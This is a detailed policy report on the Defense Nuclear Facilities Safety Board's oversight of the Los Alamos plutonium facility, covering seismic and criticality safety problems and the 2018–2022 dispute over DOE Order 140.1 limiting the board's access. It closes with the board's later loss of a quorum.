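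Secretary Chu accepted the recommendation in February 2010. In its plan that July, DOE called strengthening the whole ventilation system prohibitively expensive and unnecessary. It committed instead to ensuring that a smaller part, which filters the air leaving the building, could survive an earthquake. The list of letters in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2009-2, Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety* includes repeated requests for more time and shows that the board imposed reporting requirements in 2013 and 2014 to get a schedule for a second analysis of how the building might collapse. NNSA had first committed to that analysis in 2012 and was still working on it when the board closed the recommendation in January 2017. In its closing letter, the board credited DOE with numerous upgrades but still questioned whether PF-4 was suitable for long-term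 use.

DOE strengthened the facility's outer structure to withstand an earthquake of a size expected about once in 2,500 years, and the board's staff attribute this work to the board's recommendation. In 2015, the laboratory reinforced the stands under gloveboxes that may hold molten plutonium. The board deserves less credit for this work, because NNSA had planned it before the board objected. DOE had also committed to a wider refurbishment program before 2009 and used parts of it to carry out the recommendation.

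DOE did not keep its ventilation commitment. It split the project into smaller jobs in 2016, although it told the board in 2020 that it still intended to rely on active confinement. In March 2022, the NNSA Administrator wrote that the planned upgrades would not make the system "safety class", the grade DOE gives to equipment it relies on to protect the public. Reaching that grade would take far more work than NNSA planned. The board, which had closed its recommendation five years earlier, responded by holding a public hearing that November.

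### How the laboratory lost its criticality specialists

Criticality safety analysts work out how much plutonium people may put in one place and what may be near it. They write an evaluation for each operation, and the limits are supposed to appear in the procedures and on signs at the workstation. In 2005, NNSA found that Los Alamos depended too heavily on its specialists' own knowledge and did not meet DOE's requirements. Los Alamos National Security (LANS), a consortium that included Hanford's two main contractors, Bechtel and URS, took over the laboratory in 2006 and promised to write proper evaluations. In 2007, after the board's staff raised concerns, LANS found that the amount of material it allowed in PF-4's vault rooms could have led to a chain reaction.

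In August 2011, technicians put eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, exceeding the glovebox's limit by about 25 percent. A supervisor noticed and had a technician move the rods by hand, although the rules required everyone to leave because the water in a person's body reflects neutrons back into the plutonium. The Center for Public Integrity called the incident a near-disaster and reported that a few more rods would have caused a disaster. Such limits include a safety margin, so exceeding one by a quarter does not show how close the rods came to a chain reaction. But the technicians had ignored a sign warning against what they did, and the laboratory's managers mishandled the response.

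Most of the specialists then left. Doug Bowen, who led the laboratory's criticality safety work at the time, told the Center that 12 of the 14 staff had gone within about 18 months. He blamed a URS official who, he said, thought the laboratory did not need a criticality safety program and wanted to replace the team with URS employees. The official did not respond to the Center's questions. Bowen was a party to the dispute, but a DOE expert group reported in April 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management", and NNSA's safety chief at the time also blamed mismanagement.

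The board's staff inspected the laboratory's criticality safety program in May 2013. Kupferer and McComb (2013), in *Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reported that LANS had estimated it needed 17 qualified analysts but had two full-time and two part-time, along with three part-time subcontractors. Of PF-4's 419 operations with fissile material, 110 had no criticality evaluation. Operators mostly worked from signs rather than the written procedures, and some signs were unclear. The laboratory recorded 15 violations of criticality rules in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012.

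The board's staff themselves found one of the 15, a container of fissile material in part of a glovebox where none was allowed. At a meeting the next day, several material handlers and production managers argued that it should not count as a violation because the glovebox contained no liquids. Senior managers overruled them.

### The 2013 pause

On June 27, 2013, the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused programmatic work in PF-4. The board sent its findings to the Secretary on July 15, so its letter cannot have caused the pause, although its staff's visit may have contributed. According to the Center, officials in Washington worked with the director to stop the plutonium work. NNSA called the pause a precaution that reflected concerns shared by the laboratory and federal officials. NNSA and DOE's own experts had been reporting similar problems for eight years.

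The board had a clearer influence on how work resumed. It demanded a report within 30 days, and NNSA answered in August with seven commitments, which included writing criticality limits into procedures, checking that people could follow the procedures as written, correcting signs and labels, and retraining the people who handled the material. The commitments closely follow the actions that Kupferer and McComb proposed, and the laboratory designed its restart process around them. This is good evidence that the board changed how people worked in PF-4, though its advice arrived after work had stopped and when NNSA needed a plan to restart it.

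Everyone involved agreed that the laboratory had too few specialists, but they disagreed about the cause. The laboratory's investigators listed five root causes, including managers who had not fully embraced criticality safety, unclear responsibilities and the loss of staff. The board thought that such long-standing problems also pointed to flaws in federal oversight. NNSA partly conceded this and promised to study why it and the laboratory had let the decline continue for so long. Bowen put more weight on managers' attitudes and the pursuit of profit, and he described the departures as a result of the trouble rather than a cause. If he was right, hiring new analysts would not help for long unless managers also began to listen to them.

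The U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016) connects the departures to the violations, reporting that workers broke more rules as the remaining analysts spent less time on the floor. It also found that LANS had misread NNSA's approval of an improvement plan as permission to keep operating with deficient evaluations.

Work resumed slowly, partly because the laboratory had so few analysts to review it. The director allowed some operations with small quantities of plutonium to resume in November 2013. In May 2014, the board questioned a decision to restart higher-risk work without the evaluations the board had expected (Jacobson, 2014, *DNFSB Raises Questions about Efforts to Restart Operations at LANL'S PF-4*). A laboratory official told Jacobson that about two-thirds of the work was running again by July (2014, *A Year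 After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4 Work*).

DOE's assessors found in January 2016 that LANS was conducting the restarted work safely, with lower limits on plutonium and extra supervision, but had sharply cut the resources for sustaining the improvements. LANS declared the restart project complete in September 2016, more than three years after the pause, but the Center reported the following June that NNSA had still not allowed work with plutonium liquids to resume. An internal laboratory report had estimated in 2013 that idling the facility cost as much as $1.36 million a day in lost productivity.

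NNSA's head, Frank Klotz, disputed the Center's investigation, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Klotz Responds to LANL PF-4 Safety Investigation* (2017). Craig Leasure, a senior laboratory manager, told employees in a memo that they had made many improvements over the previous decade (Los Alamos Daily Post, *LANL Internal Memo Addresses Ongoing Safety Improvements At TA-55 Plutonium Facility*, 2017). The laboratory had made real progress, but NNSA's top safety official, James McConnell, had told a public hearing earlier that month that it was still not where NNSA needed it to be.

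On August 16 of that year, the board's staff watched a crew cast plutonium and saw them follow the rules carefully. The next day, the same people moved an object into a glovebox without using a required part of the procedure, and put too much plutonium in the glovebox. The board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (2018) describes the incident and concludes that the workforce had not fully accepted the need to follow the rules at all times. Visits by both the board and DOE are limited because inspectors mostly see how people work when inspectors are present.

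The board's staff also found that the laboratory's 2017 improvement plan repeated many of the actions in its 2014 plan, which it had declared complete. The staff still thought the laboratory could operate safely if it followed the temporary limits properly. A new contractor, Triad, inherited the backlog. *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending April 26, 2019* (Plaue and Gutowski, 2019) stated that half of the laboratory's 420 fissile material operations had evaluations that did not fully comply with the rules. Citing a DOE review, ExchangeMonitor (2021) reported that Triad had the 27 analysts it said it needed by May 2021. However, attrition was averaging about 16 percent, and Triad had planned for 10 percent.

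### The October 2025 report

The board returned to the earthquake problem on October 10, 2025, about a week before it dropped to one member. It sent Energy Secretary Chris Wright a letter and a staff report on a draft safety analysis that Triad had submitted in April 2024. The staff concluded that PF-4 had an adequate set of safety controls overall, but that Triad had not fully justified its estimate of how well they would work.

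Triad's analysts estimated that a fire after an earthquake would expose a person off the site to 257 rem without controls and about 7 rem with them. DOE's guideline is still 25 rem. The 2009 estimate of over 2,500 rem came from a different analysis, so the drop since then does not measure how much safer the building has become.

Much of the reduction from 257 to 7 depends on the sprinklers. Engineers recorded the furniture and other combustible material in each laboratory room, and analysts used a computer model to estimate how large a fire it would feed. The analysts calculated that the sprinklers would come on within about three minutes and cool the fire, leaving less hot air to push plutonium out of the room. They used other models to estimate how much plutonium would escape from the building and how the wind would carry it. They estimated that 1.6 to 6.7 percent of the airborne material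 on the first floor would get out. The equivalent figure for Livermore's plutonium building, where DOE relies on fans and filters, is 0.0002 percent, which analysts calculate by multiplying the leakage of two filters.

The board's staff thought several of Triad's assumptions were too favorable:

- The analysts used a single arrangement of open doors and standing walls for each type of accident, although the interior walls might fall in an earthquake.
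- They assumed that the sprinklers would shrink a fire, whereas safety analysts usually assume that sprinklers only stop it from growing.
- They passed results from one computer model to the next without calculating how the errors would accumulate.
- No binding safety requirement limited the amount of combustible material in a room, and the staff had often found trash left where it was not allowed.

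Triad's analysts answered some of these concerns. They tested several of the staff's alternative arrangements and found most of them less dangerous than the one they had used. They also calculated that the sprinklers would still work with three times the expected combustible material, and pointed out that PF-4 contains much less to burn than the buildings for which such sprinklers are designed. Their best argument is that they had pessimistically assumed the plutonium would already be outside the gloveboxes and in the air when the fire started.

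The true dose would have to be about 3.6 times the estimate of 7 rem to exceed the guideline. That margin would be reasonable for a well-tested calculation, but the board's staff knew of no earlier use in the nuclear industry of sprinklers to reduce an estimated dose in this way. Triad also made a disputed assumption that solutions of plutonium-238 would spill first and not boil. Boiling solutions release about 67 times as much material as solutions that only get hot. The dispute concerns only one type of material and does not show that the total is wrong, but it shows how much a single assumption can change the estimated release from that material.

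The staff also reviewed the physical upgrades. The laboratory had braced some ventilation ducts and installed earthquake-resistant fan controls, and it was working on a second backup power supply. Funding problems had delayed new fans, a diesel generator and the replacement of an obsolete power supply, even though much of the equipment for that replacement was already on site. Many gloveboxes for plutonium-238 still could not withstand the earthquakes they were supposed to withstand. Until the laboratory finishes separating PF-4's water supply from weaker buildings nearby, workers have to go outside after an earthquake and close valves by hand to keep water available for the sprinklers.

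The laboratory began installing emergency lights that would survive an earthquake after the board's staff pointed out that the dose estimate depends partly on how long people take to leave the building, since they open doors on the way out. This was the most direct example of the board's influence and one of the least expensive. By August 2025, the laboratory had installed more than half of the lights.

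DOE does not appear to have published a reply to the letter. The board asked for a briefing within 12 months, by October 10, 2026, and annually after that until the laboratory finishes the upgrades. NNSA's Los Alamos office did respond to the staff's technical comments, adopting almost half of them in its own review. It returned a revised analysis to Triad for further changes in August 2025, according to the board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 15, 2025* (2025). The following February, it approved a revision of the safety basis with conditions, according to the board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026* (2026). Triad then had 60 days to submit an implementation plan, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026).

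### Pit production and the remaining risk

NNSA has a serious case for accepting the remaining risk. The estimated dose is below DOE's guideline, and even the board's staff agreed that DOE's standards allow passive confinement. Making the ventilation safety class would require major construction in a building that the country cannot easily do without. The pause showed how disruptive it is to stop work there. In 2017, the Center reported that Los Alamos had not made a usable new pit in at least six years, mostly because of its safety deficiencies. The pause cannot explain all of that, since the six years began before it. But the work stopped in 2013 because safety had been neglected, not because of the cost of improving it.

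DOE can also accept a risk above its own guideline, because it both sets the guideline and decides on exceptions. It plans to bring large amounts of plutonium-238 from Idaho to PF-4 for repackaging. For some earthquake scenarios, the estimated dose to the public from this work was very high even with the existing controls. DOE headquarters approved the work on condition that the laboratory check more closely for combustible material, in line with the board's 2022 advice.

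Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, took the October report to mean that DOE was putting new production capability ahead of safety infrastructure. The staff were more cautious and attributed the delays to inconsistent funding and other causes. The budget gives Shetty's reading some support. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reported that NNSA requested $4.9 billion for pit production and related facilities in fiscal 2027, up from $3.4 billion the year before. The request covers Savannah River as well as Los Alamos, but its size makes a shortage of money for a backup power supply harder to excuse.

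Los Alamos completed its first pit for the new W87-1 warhead in October 2024 and is supposed to make 30 pits a year by 2030. In April 2026, NNSA published a draft environmental study that considers making up to 80 a year there. DOE has withheld other studies of pit production from the board. In 2018, the board's staff warned that faster work could make it harder for the laboratory to operate safely while its criticality safety program still fell short of the rules.

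## DOE Order 140.1 and its reversal, 2018–2022

The board's staff found the problems at Los Alamos by walking through the building, reading draft calculations and questioning the people who had made them. They could do this only because DOE and its contractors cooperated. On May 14, 2018, DOE issued Order 140.1, an internal directive on when its employees and contractors had to cooperate with the board. Congress overrode most of the order's limits in December 2019, and DOE replaced it in June 2020. Much of the evidence about this period comes from an audit GAO published in October 2020.

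### Where the order came from

DOE previously followed a manual that it first wrote with the board's help in 1996 and last revised in 2001. The manual committed DOE to full cooperation. If the board's staff insisted they needed an unfinished document, DOE's contact person was to hand it over with a note on its status. DOE reviewed the manual in January 2002 and decided to keep it unchanged.

DOE's leaders later came to think the Department deferred too much to the board. In May 2006, the Secretary told staff to pay attention to the board's advice but never to "confuse advice with authority and accountability". Under the principle DOE calls line management accountability, the managers who run an operation are responsible for its safety. If they treat an adviser's remarks as instructions, it becomes unclear who made a decision and who should answer for it. DOE tried several times between 2006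 and 2011 to rewrite the manual but never finished.

The complaint had some basis. In 2015, a commission that Congress had ordered to study the national laboratories reported that they sometimes mistook the board's updates on a facility for formal recommendations and followed them. In April 2017, the National Laboratory Directors' Council, made up of the heads of DOE's 17 laboratories, wrote that DOE had let the board become the de facto regulator of all DOE operations, including civilian ones. The directors asked DOE to stop applying advice meant for high-hazard defense facilities to facilities that did no defense work.

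But DOE had largely created this problem itself by deciding how widely to apply the board's advice. It could have told its own staff where the advice applied without changing the board's access. A month after the directors' report, however, DOE's task force on cutting regulation told a working group to confine the board's recommendations to high-hazard defense facilities. The directors had wanted a clearer line between defense and civilian facilities. The task force added a distinction between high-hazard and lower-hazard defense facilities, which DOE later built into the order.

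The Deputy Secretary approved the project in September 2017 to make the laboratories more efficient and cut costs. The drafting team included people from some of the laboratories. DOE told the board in written answers, collected in DNFSB's *Public Hearing* (2018), that it had given comments from contractors and laboratories the same weight as comments from federal staff. The organizations that the board oversees therefore had more say than the board in the rules for dealing with it, and the board had almost none. The board asked for the draft in December 2017. NNSA's Administrator gave a copy to the board's acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, on April 26, 2018, less than three weeks before DOE issued the order. Hamilton sent back informal suggestions, and NNSA adopted some of them but kept the limits on which facilities the board could oversee and whose safety it could consider.

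### The order against the statute

In 2018, the law required the Secretary to give the board "ready access" to whatever facilities, personnel and information "the Board considers necessary" for its work. DOE copied most of this sentence into Order 140.1 but dropped the words "the Board considers", leaving DOE to decide what was necessary.

The order also excluded facilities in hazard category 3, where an accident would do serious harm only close to the source, and any that DOE ranked lower. The statute does not mention hazard categories, so DOE could now narrow the board's reach by how it ranked facilities. The board could still ask for the information behind any ranking below category 2.

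The order also exempted any facility or activity that could not harm public health and safety. DOE defined this as the health and safety of "individuals located beyond the site boundaries", which made the exemption potentially much broader than the hazard limit. DOE staff could treat a category 2 building as exempt if DOE judged that nobody outside the site was in danger, even though an accident there could seriously injure people elsewhere on the site.

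In an October 2018 presentation, *Impacts of Department of Energy Order 140.1*, the board's staff estimated that the order could limit the board's oversight to 29 percent of DOE's defense nuclear facilities. If the total was then close to the 150 or so that the board counted in 2020, more than 100 facilities would have lost board oversight. The staff expected large reductions at most sites and no role for the board at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the underground repository in New Mexico for plutonium-contaminated waste. The actual number would have depended on how broadly DOE applied its exemptions.

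The statute let DOE refuse access on two grounds, a missing clearance and no need for the information, both of which concerned the individual asking. Order 140.1 kept those grounds and added three. The Secretary or a delegate could also refuse a request if it had no reasonable relationship to the board's functions, if it sought deliberative or otherwise privileged material, or if fulfilling it would violate the Privacy Act, which protects personal records. The Privacy Act ground could affect the board's work because its staff sometimes need to see workers' radiation exposure records. The 2001 manual had explained that DOE could share those records without violating the act.

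The dispute over deliberative material was the most important of these in practice. Agencies commonly protect drafts and internal advice so that staff can disagree and change their minds before the agency decides. The board replied that Congress had asked it to give its views early in a facility's design, while DOE could still act on them, and that it could not do so if it saw only finished decisions. On construction, the board's argument is stronger than the case for withholding drafts, as the easy removal of the brittle pipe fittings at Savannah River showed.

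DOE also wanted more control over who spoke to the board. Its training slides for the order, prepared by the office that handles relations with the board, included a topic on the federal staff who would act as "Departmental Site Liaison". DOE later told Congress that it had defined federal and contractor responsibilities to make dealings with the board consistent and predictable. This is a reasonable aim for a large organization, and contradictory answers from different offices would not help the board either. But contractor representatives at Los Alamos, Pantex and Savannah River told GAO that it was no longer clear whether contractor staff could speak to the board's staff without a federal official present. The board had already objected to managers escorting employees to interviews at Hanford.

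GAO concluded that DOE had contradicted the 2018 statute in four places: it left out the words about who decides, set a limit by hazard category, and allowed refusals on two grounds, deliberation and privacy. DOE objected that GAO had no basis for this conclusion. GAO replied that these provisions either conflicted with the wording of the law or had no counterpart in it, and that DOE had offered no legal analysis to defend them.

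### Whether workers are part of the public

DOE had a stronger legal argument for its definition of the public. The statute directed the board to help protect "public health and safety" but did not define "public". After DOE issued the order, its lawyers drafted an opinion that the phrase excluded workers. They relied on the definition of "public liability" elsewhere in the Atomic Energy Act and on part of the legislative history. Energy Secretary Rick Perry made a similar argument to the board in December 2018, writing that the Act and its history distinguish the public's radiation exposure from workers' occupational exposure. In 2012, DOE's Deputy General Counsel had already told the board that investigations into worker safety exceeded its authority.

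The board replied that the Act never uses a site's boundary to define the public. It also pointed to decades of precedent, including DOE's own. The board had told Congress in its first annual report, in 1991, that it counted workers as part of the public. Between 1992 and 2015, DOE sent Congress 24 annual reports on its dealings with the board, and 18 of them mentioned the board's authority over worker safety. GAO found at least seven recommendations about worker safety, all of which DOE had accepted without questioning the board's right to make them; the board counted at least 13.

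Even so, the auditors treated this clause differently from the other four. They found that it departed from both agencies' longstanding interpretation of the statute, but not that it contradicted the statute's text. An agency may reinterpret a law if it gives a reasoned explanation, but DOE had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier position, and its lawyers had still not finished their opinion in August 2020. This finding is narrower than the board's claim that the definition was inconsistent with the Act, and it leaves open whether DOE could have defended the definition with a better explanation.

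The board's staff collected cases for their presentation that illustrate the order's practical stakes. One concerned Building 235-F at Savannah River. In 2012, the board warned that a fire there could give people nearby a dose of 27,000 rem if nothing prevented or contained it. More than 1,000 people routinely worked in the area. Over the next three years, DOE cleared out combustible material, cut power to electrical equipment and removed some of it, and installed a fire alarm. Because the site is very large, such a fire might not have endangered anyone outside it. In that case, DOE's staff could have used the order to avoid discussing the hazard with the board.

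The presentation also listed the board's 2013 letter on criticality safety at Los Alamos among letters on topics that DOE was now restricting. A criticality accident mainly threatens people in the room, so a board limited to protecting people beyond the site boundary would have had little standing to raise the issue.

### Letters and hearings

The board held three public hearings on the order, in Washington in August and November 2018 and in Albuquerque in February 2019. At the first, Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette said the old manual was out of date and had blurred the difference between DOE, which owns and regulates its facilities, and outside advisers such as the board. Hamilton wrote to Perry on September 17 that this testimony had confirmed the board's fear that DOE was trying to diminish the board's ability to do its job. He objected to the order's exemptions, its definition of the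 public, its omission of wording on who decides, and its limits on deliberative material. He said the board would work with Perry on revisions if Perry suspended the order. Perry did not suspend it, and replied in December that it neither reduced the board's legal authority nor hindered cooperation.

No member of the board sided with DOE, though the four members came from both parties and disagreed about much else in those years. The board's letter to Congress that September described its view as "unanimous", according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018). All four voted in October to approve the staff's presentation. In April 2019, Hamilton told a House subcommittee that the members still agreed the order directly conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act.

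At the November hearing, the head of DOE's cleanup office, Anne White, argued that the order applied to DOE's personnel, not the board's, and so could not limit what the board did. Hamilton partly agreed. He told the House subcommittee that he saw very little direct risk to the board's access, because DOE's orders do not bind it, but he worried that the board would have to resort to stronger tools such as subpoenas, which would slow its work. White was right that DOE cannot amend a statute with an internal order. But the board gets almost all its information from DOE and contractor employees, and an employee who must choose between an order from headquarters and the board's reading of the law will probably follow the order.

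The Energy Communities Alliance, which represents local governments near DOE's sites, took a position between the two agencies. It testified that it could support the changes if DOE modified and clarified the wording. The group also asked the board to propose specific language and meet with DOE, according to its *Nuclear safety board holds hearing with DOE on role of oversight*. The board had already offered to collaborate, but only if DOE first suspended the order.

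### What happened at the sites

Chris Roscetti, the board's technical director, said that the order could cut the number of facilities open to the board by about 70 percent, deny it access to documented safety analyses, and keep resident inspectors out of meetings with federal and contractor staff, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, a trade newsletter. Hamilton worried that the board might lose its oversight of criticality safety programs. Only some of the effects that Roscetti and Hamilton warned about occurred.

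From August 2019 to October 2020, GAO looked for actual effects of the order. It interviewed resident inspectors, federal officials and contractors at the five sites where the board has inspectors. It also visited Los Alamos, Pantex and Savannah River, which it chose partly because the board had already complained of refusals or delays there. GAO's examples therefore illustrate problems that could occur under the order, but they can't be used to estimate how often those problems occurred. A House committee had asked GAO to evaluate the order's impact on public and worker safety, but GAO reported on how the order affected cooperation between the agencies, so the audit cannot show whether it made any facility more dangerous.

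The clearest exclusion of the board's staff was at Pantex. Before technicians work on a type of nuclear weapon, specialists review the planned operation for ways it could go wrong. After briefings and demonstrations, they deliberate on which deficiencies to report. The board's staff had observed these reviews since the 1990s, often including the deliberations. NNSA then excluded the staff from the deliberations for about two years, and they did not attend any in 2019.

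NNSA argued that the specialists had to be able to speak freely. Its own senior managers stayed out of the deliberations for the same reason, and it offered the board's staff a briefing afterward. The argument is serious, since a reviewer may hesitate to raise a tentative concern in front of someone whose agency publishes weekly reports. The board answered that its staff could not reach an independent judgment from someone else's summary. A summary may also omit concerns that the group dropped but an outside expert might have wanted to pursue. The board's staff had attended for so long that NNSA should have been able to cite cases in which their presence had silenced someone, but GAO's account contains none.

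It is unclear how much of this the order caused. According to a letter from the board, the exclusion began in March 2018, when an official who managed some of the reviews told the board's staff that they could no longer attend. DOE did not issue the order until two months later, but its internal reviewers had approved the draft on March 7, and the official may have been anticipating it. A senior NNSA official confirmed the decision by email in May. The order's role is clearer in a later case. In April 2020, almost four months after Congress changed the law, another NNSA official turned a resident inspector away from a deliberation and cited the order as the reason.

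The board's staff also waited longer for documents at some sites. At Los Alamos, DOE's cleanup office began sending every document the board requested through a single reviewer. At Savannah River, NNSA's field office required five senior managers, including its own head, to approve each document before it went to the board's headquarters. The other DOE office at each site let contractors answer the board directly in most cases. GAO compared the two offices' response times at Savannah River from January 2017 to July 2020 and found that NNSA's median response time rose more after May 2018, even though NNSA had received about 550 requests and the cleanup office about 3,700.

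Both offices at each site were working under the same order, so the order alone cannot explain the difference. Local managers decided how many signatures to require. But DOE had given them new reasons to refuse requests and little guidance on how to apply them, and a cautious manager could easily respond by having everything checked. DOE defended its record by noting that it had provided more than 4,000 documents since issuing the order, but that total does not show how long anyone waited for them. It is also hard to reconcile with DOE's statement that a typical request covers at least ten documents, since the board had made about 4,250 requests at Savannah River alone in three and a half years. The two sets of figures must have been counted differently.

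When the board complained to the Secretary about overdue document requests, DOE usually resolved them. In January 2020, the board raised five requests at Los Alamos, some from the previous September, and DOE provided the documents or otherwise resolved the requests within days. In May, it raised ten requests at Savannah River that were only about a month old, and those documents also arrived soon afterward. The Savannah River delays are weaker evidence against the order because the staff made those requests during the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic.

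Elsewhere, the order mostly caused confusion. A contractor at the Y-12 uranium plant struggled to write local procedures because the order implied bigger changes than DOE's leaders had described at the hearings. An official at Savannah River planned to keep discussing worker safety with the board's staff, since headquarters had sent mixed messages about it. In January 2020, 20 months after DOE issued the order, a contractor's liaison at Hanford had only recently learned of it. Another liaison there told GAO that their company was not yet following the order because it was not in the company's contract.

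The order probably also contributed to the dispute over the first Pantex implementation plan. The 2001 manual had set out points at which DOE should consult the board's staff while writing such a plan. The order had none, and DOE wrote the plan without consulting the board's staff. An NNSA official at Pantex later said that involving them earlier would have saved work. When DOE revised the plan in 2020, its staff and the board's staff talked frequently, which the board praised as a best practice.

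The worst predictions about the order did not come true in any recorded case. GAO gave no example of DOE barring the board's staff from a building because of the building's hazard category. The board's first report to Congress on refused requests, which covered the second half of 2019, listed only the Pantex deliberations and several delays. The order was in force for just over two years, and for most of that time the board, GAO or Congress was publicly examining it. This scrutiny may have led DOE's staff to use their new powers less than they otherwise would have.

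### The 2019 amendments

Congress settled most of the disputes over wording through the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020, which became law on December 20, 2019. It added employees and contractors to the people whose safety the board considers, so DOE could no longer argue that "public" excluded them. It also required DOE to give the board access to facilities regardless of their hazard category, and changed "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access". In March 2020, the board told its staff that this wording ruled out unreasonable delays and unreasonable bureaucratic procedures.

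Congress kept the two original reasons for refusing the board access and specified that they were the only ones. It dealt with deliberative material less directly, by forbidding the board to publish any that DOE gives it. This implies that DOE must share such material, because otherwise the board would have nothing to keep secret. The ban also benefited DOE by giving the board a legal duty to protect DOE's drafts.

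The act did not mention meetings, so NNSA could still argue that the right to see deliberative information did not include the right to attend them. In April 2020, a week after the board protested the latest exclusion at Pantex, NNSA's Administrator agreed to let the board's staff observe deliberations again on a trial basis. NNSA could withdraw this access, and she reserved the right to keep the staff out of particular sessions if the chairman of the review group asked.

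The amended law left a larger gap in its rules on refusals. The Secretary may still deny access to a person who "does not need such access in connection with the duties of such person". The board read this as a rule about individuals. On that reading, DOE might deny files on Hanford's tanks to an engineer who reviews fire protection at Pantex, but it could not use the clause to refuse the board as a whole. Some lawyers at DOE and NNSA suggested to GAO that the clause allowed refusals for broader reasons, but did not specify them. NNSA's General Counsel said the Department had no written interpretation. If DOE may decide what the board's duties require, it regains much of the control that Congress had just taken away.

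In the same act, Congress introduced twice-yearly reports on refusals, which make an outright refusal embarrassing. The reports do not have to cover offices that take months to answer, but the board described such delays in its first report.

### The replacement order and the auditors' advice

In a statement accompanying a spending act that December, Congress told DOE to "collaborate with the DNFSB" on the board's concerns about the order. DOE instead drafted the new version on its own and sent it to the board on February 26, 2020. Two days later, the board replied that the draft would "satisfactorily resolve the statutory concerns" it had raised. DOE issued it as Order 140.1A on June 15.

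The main change was in the exemptions. DOE's summary page for the 2018 order lists hazard category 3 facilities among them (DOE, 2018), while the page for the 2020 order lists only exclusions much like those in the statute (DOE, 2020). GAO confirmed that the provisions it had considered inconsistent with the statute were gone.

The auditors were less satisfied with what DOE had left out. DOE had changed only what the new law required. It repeated the clause about people who do not need access but did not explain how it interpreted that language. The new order and its guide gave no directions for consulting the board's staff on an implementation plan, and the order did not mention attending the Pantex reviews. DOE also planned no new training because it said staff already understood the order, but many of those interviewed had received little or no training on the first version.

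GAO recommended that the two agencies negotiate a written agreement covering both the disputed clause and their routine dealings. It also asked DOE to write clearer guidance on document requests and give its staff more training. DOE accepted the agreement and the guidance but refused to provide more training, saying its existing training was adequate. That refusal is hard to defend given the confusion at Hanford and Y-12, but more training would not have done much to resolve the central disagreement, because DOE's own lawyers had not settled what the clause meant.

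### The 2022 memorandum of understanding

The agreement took more than a year to negotiate. Weapons Complex Monitor's *DNFSB, DOE Still Working Out Information Sharing* (2021) reported in February that the two sides were still revising a draft. Access seems to have improved before they finished. According to Weapons Complex Monitor's *DOE Didn’t Say ‘No’ to DNFSB in 2021, MOU Still in Works* (2022), the board told Congress that DOE had refused none of its requests for information in the second half of 2021, which meant no refusals in the first year of the Biden administration. The amended statute and the replacement order probably helped, but DOE's leadership had also changed, and the reports to Congress don't show how much each change contributed.

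Deputy Secretary David Turk and the board's chair, Joyce Connery, signed the memorandum of understanding on February 17, 2022. According to Exchange Monitor's *Deal Makes Clear DOE to Fully Cooperate with DNFSB Fact Finding*, DOE promised to "fully cooperate" with the board and to restrict access only in limited cases, such as when a board representative lacks the right security clearance. That example concerns an individual, which fits the board's reading of the statute better than the broader reading some DOE lawyers had suggested.

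Career officials from both agencies then wrote a supplementary agreement on how to carry out the memorandum and completed it on June 1, according to DNFSB's *U.S. Department of Energy and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safty Board Finalize Document* (2022). Under the published version, DOE's *Supplementary Agreement for MOU* (2022), resident inspectors would have access to facilities, personnel and information equivalent to that of site employees. This standard was more useful than "full cooperation" because staff at a site already know what their colleagues may see and where they may go. Contractors could also use it to decide how to treat an inspector who arrived without a federal escort.

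The 2019 amendments bind every Secretary until Congress changes them, and DOE cannot lawfully restore the hazard limit or the old definition of the public through another internal order. The 2022 arrangements are less secure. Agencies generally cannot enforce a memorandum of understanding against each other in court, so its value depends on whether later officials choose to keep it. The statute also still contains the clause about people who do not need access, which a future Secretary could read more broadly despite the memorandum. Turk and Connery had negotiated when DOE was not refusing the board anything. In 2026, under different leaders, DOE returned to several of its 2018 arguments.

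## A board without a quorum

By the time DOE returned to those arguments, the board had only one member left. The other four seats were empty because two presidents in a row had failed to keep them filled. The board's own members had damaged its standing some years earlier, which mattered because an agency that cannot issue orders depends heavily on its reputation. Malone, in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, quotes a GAO director, Nathan Anderson, as saying that the board "operates with the power of persuasion".

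### A divided board

In June 2017, the board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed abolishing it in a private letter to the White House budget director. He argued that the board was a relic of the Cold War and duplicated DOE's own oversight. The Center for Public Integrity made the letter public that October, and Sullivan resigned early the next year. Congress, which alone had the power to abolish the board, did not do so.

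In August 2018, the acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, announced a plan to cut the staff by roughly a third while stationing more inspectors at the sites. The plan had some merit, because resident inspectors see work that nobody in Washington sees. But the board also needs specialists who can scrutinize a dose calculation or a criticality evaluation, and most of them work at headquarters. The timing was also odd, because Hamilton opened the hearings on Order 140.1 that same month. The board was protesting that DOE would restrict its work while planning to do that work with far fewer people. Congress soon blocked the plan.

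Two outside reviews that year looked for the cause of the trouble. The board had hired the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on government management, to do one. The Inspector General of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who is also the board's Inspector General, did the other. According to GAO, both mainly blamed a divisive and dysfunctional relationship among the members. Members and staff had lost confidence in each other, and people who dealt with the agency doubted that it could do its job. The Academy put the staff's engagement and satisfaction score for 2017 at about 39 out of 100.

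These findings were about management and do not show that the board's technical advice was wrong. Despite their quarrels, the members unanimously opposed Order 140.1. But the findings made the board easier to dismiss when DOE was arguing that it deferred to the board too much.

### What GAO found repaired

In September 2025, GAO reported on 41 recommendations that it, the Academy and the Inspector General had made to the board over the previous decade. The board had fully carried out 36 of them and partly carried out the other five. It had appointed an executive director of operations, a post Congress required in 2019, to handle daily management so that members could concentrate on strategy. Members were relying less on written votes and more on discussion, some of it in private, as Congress had allowed. The staff's engagement score reached 70 in 2024.

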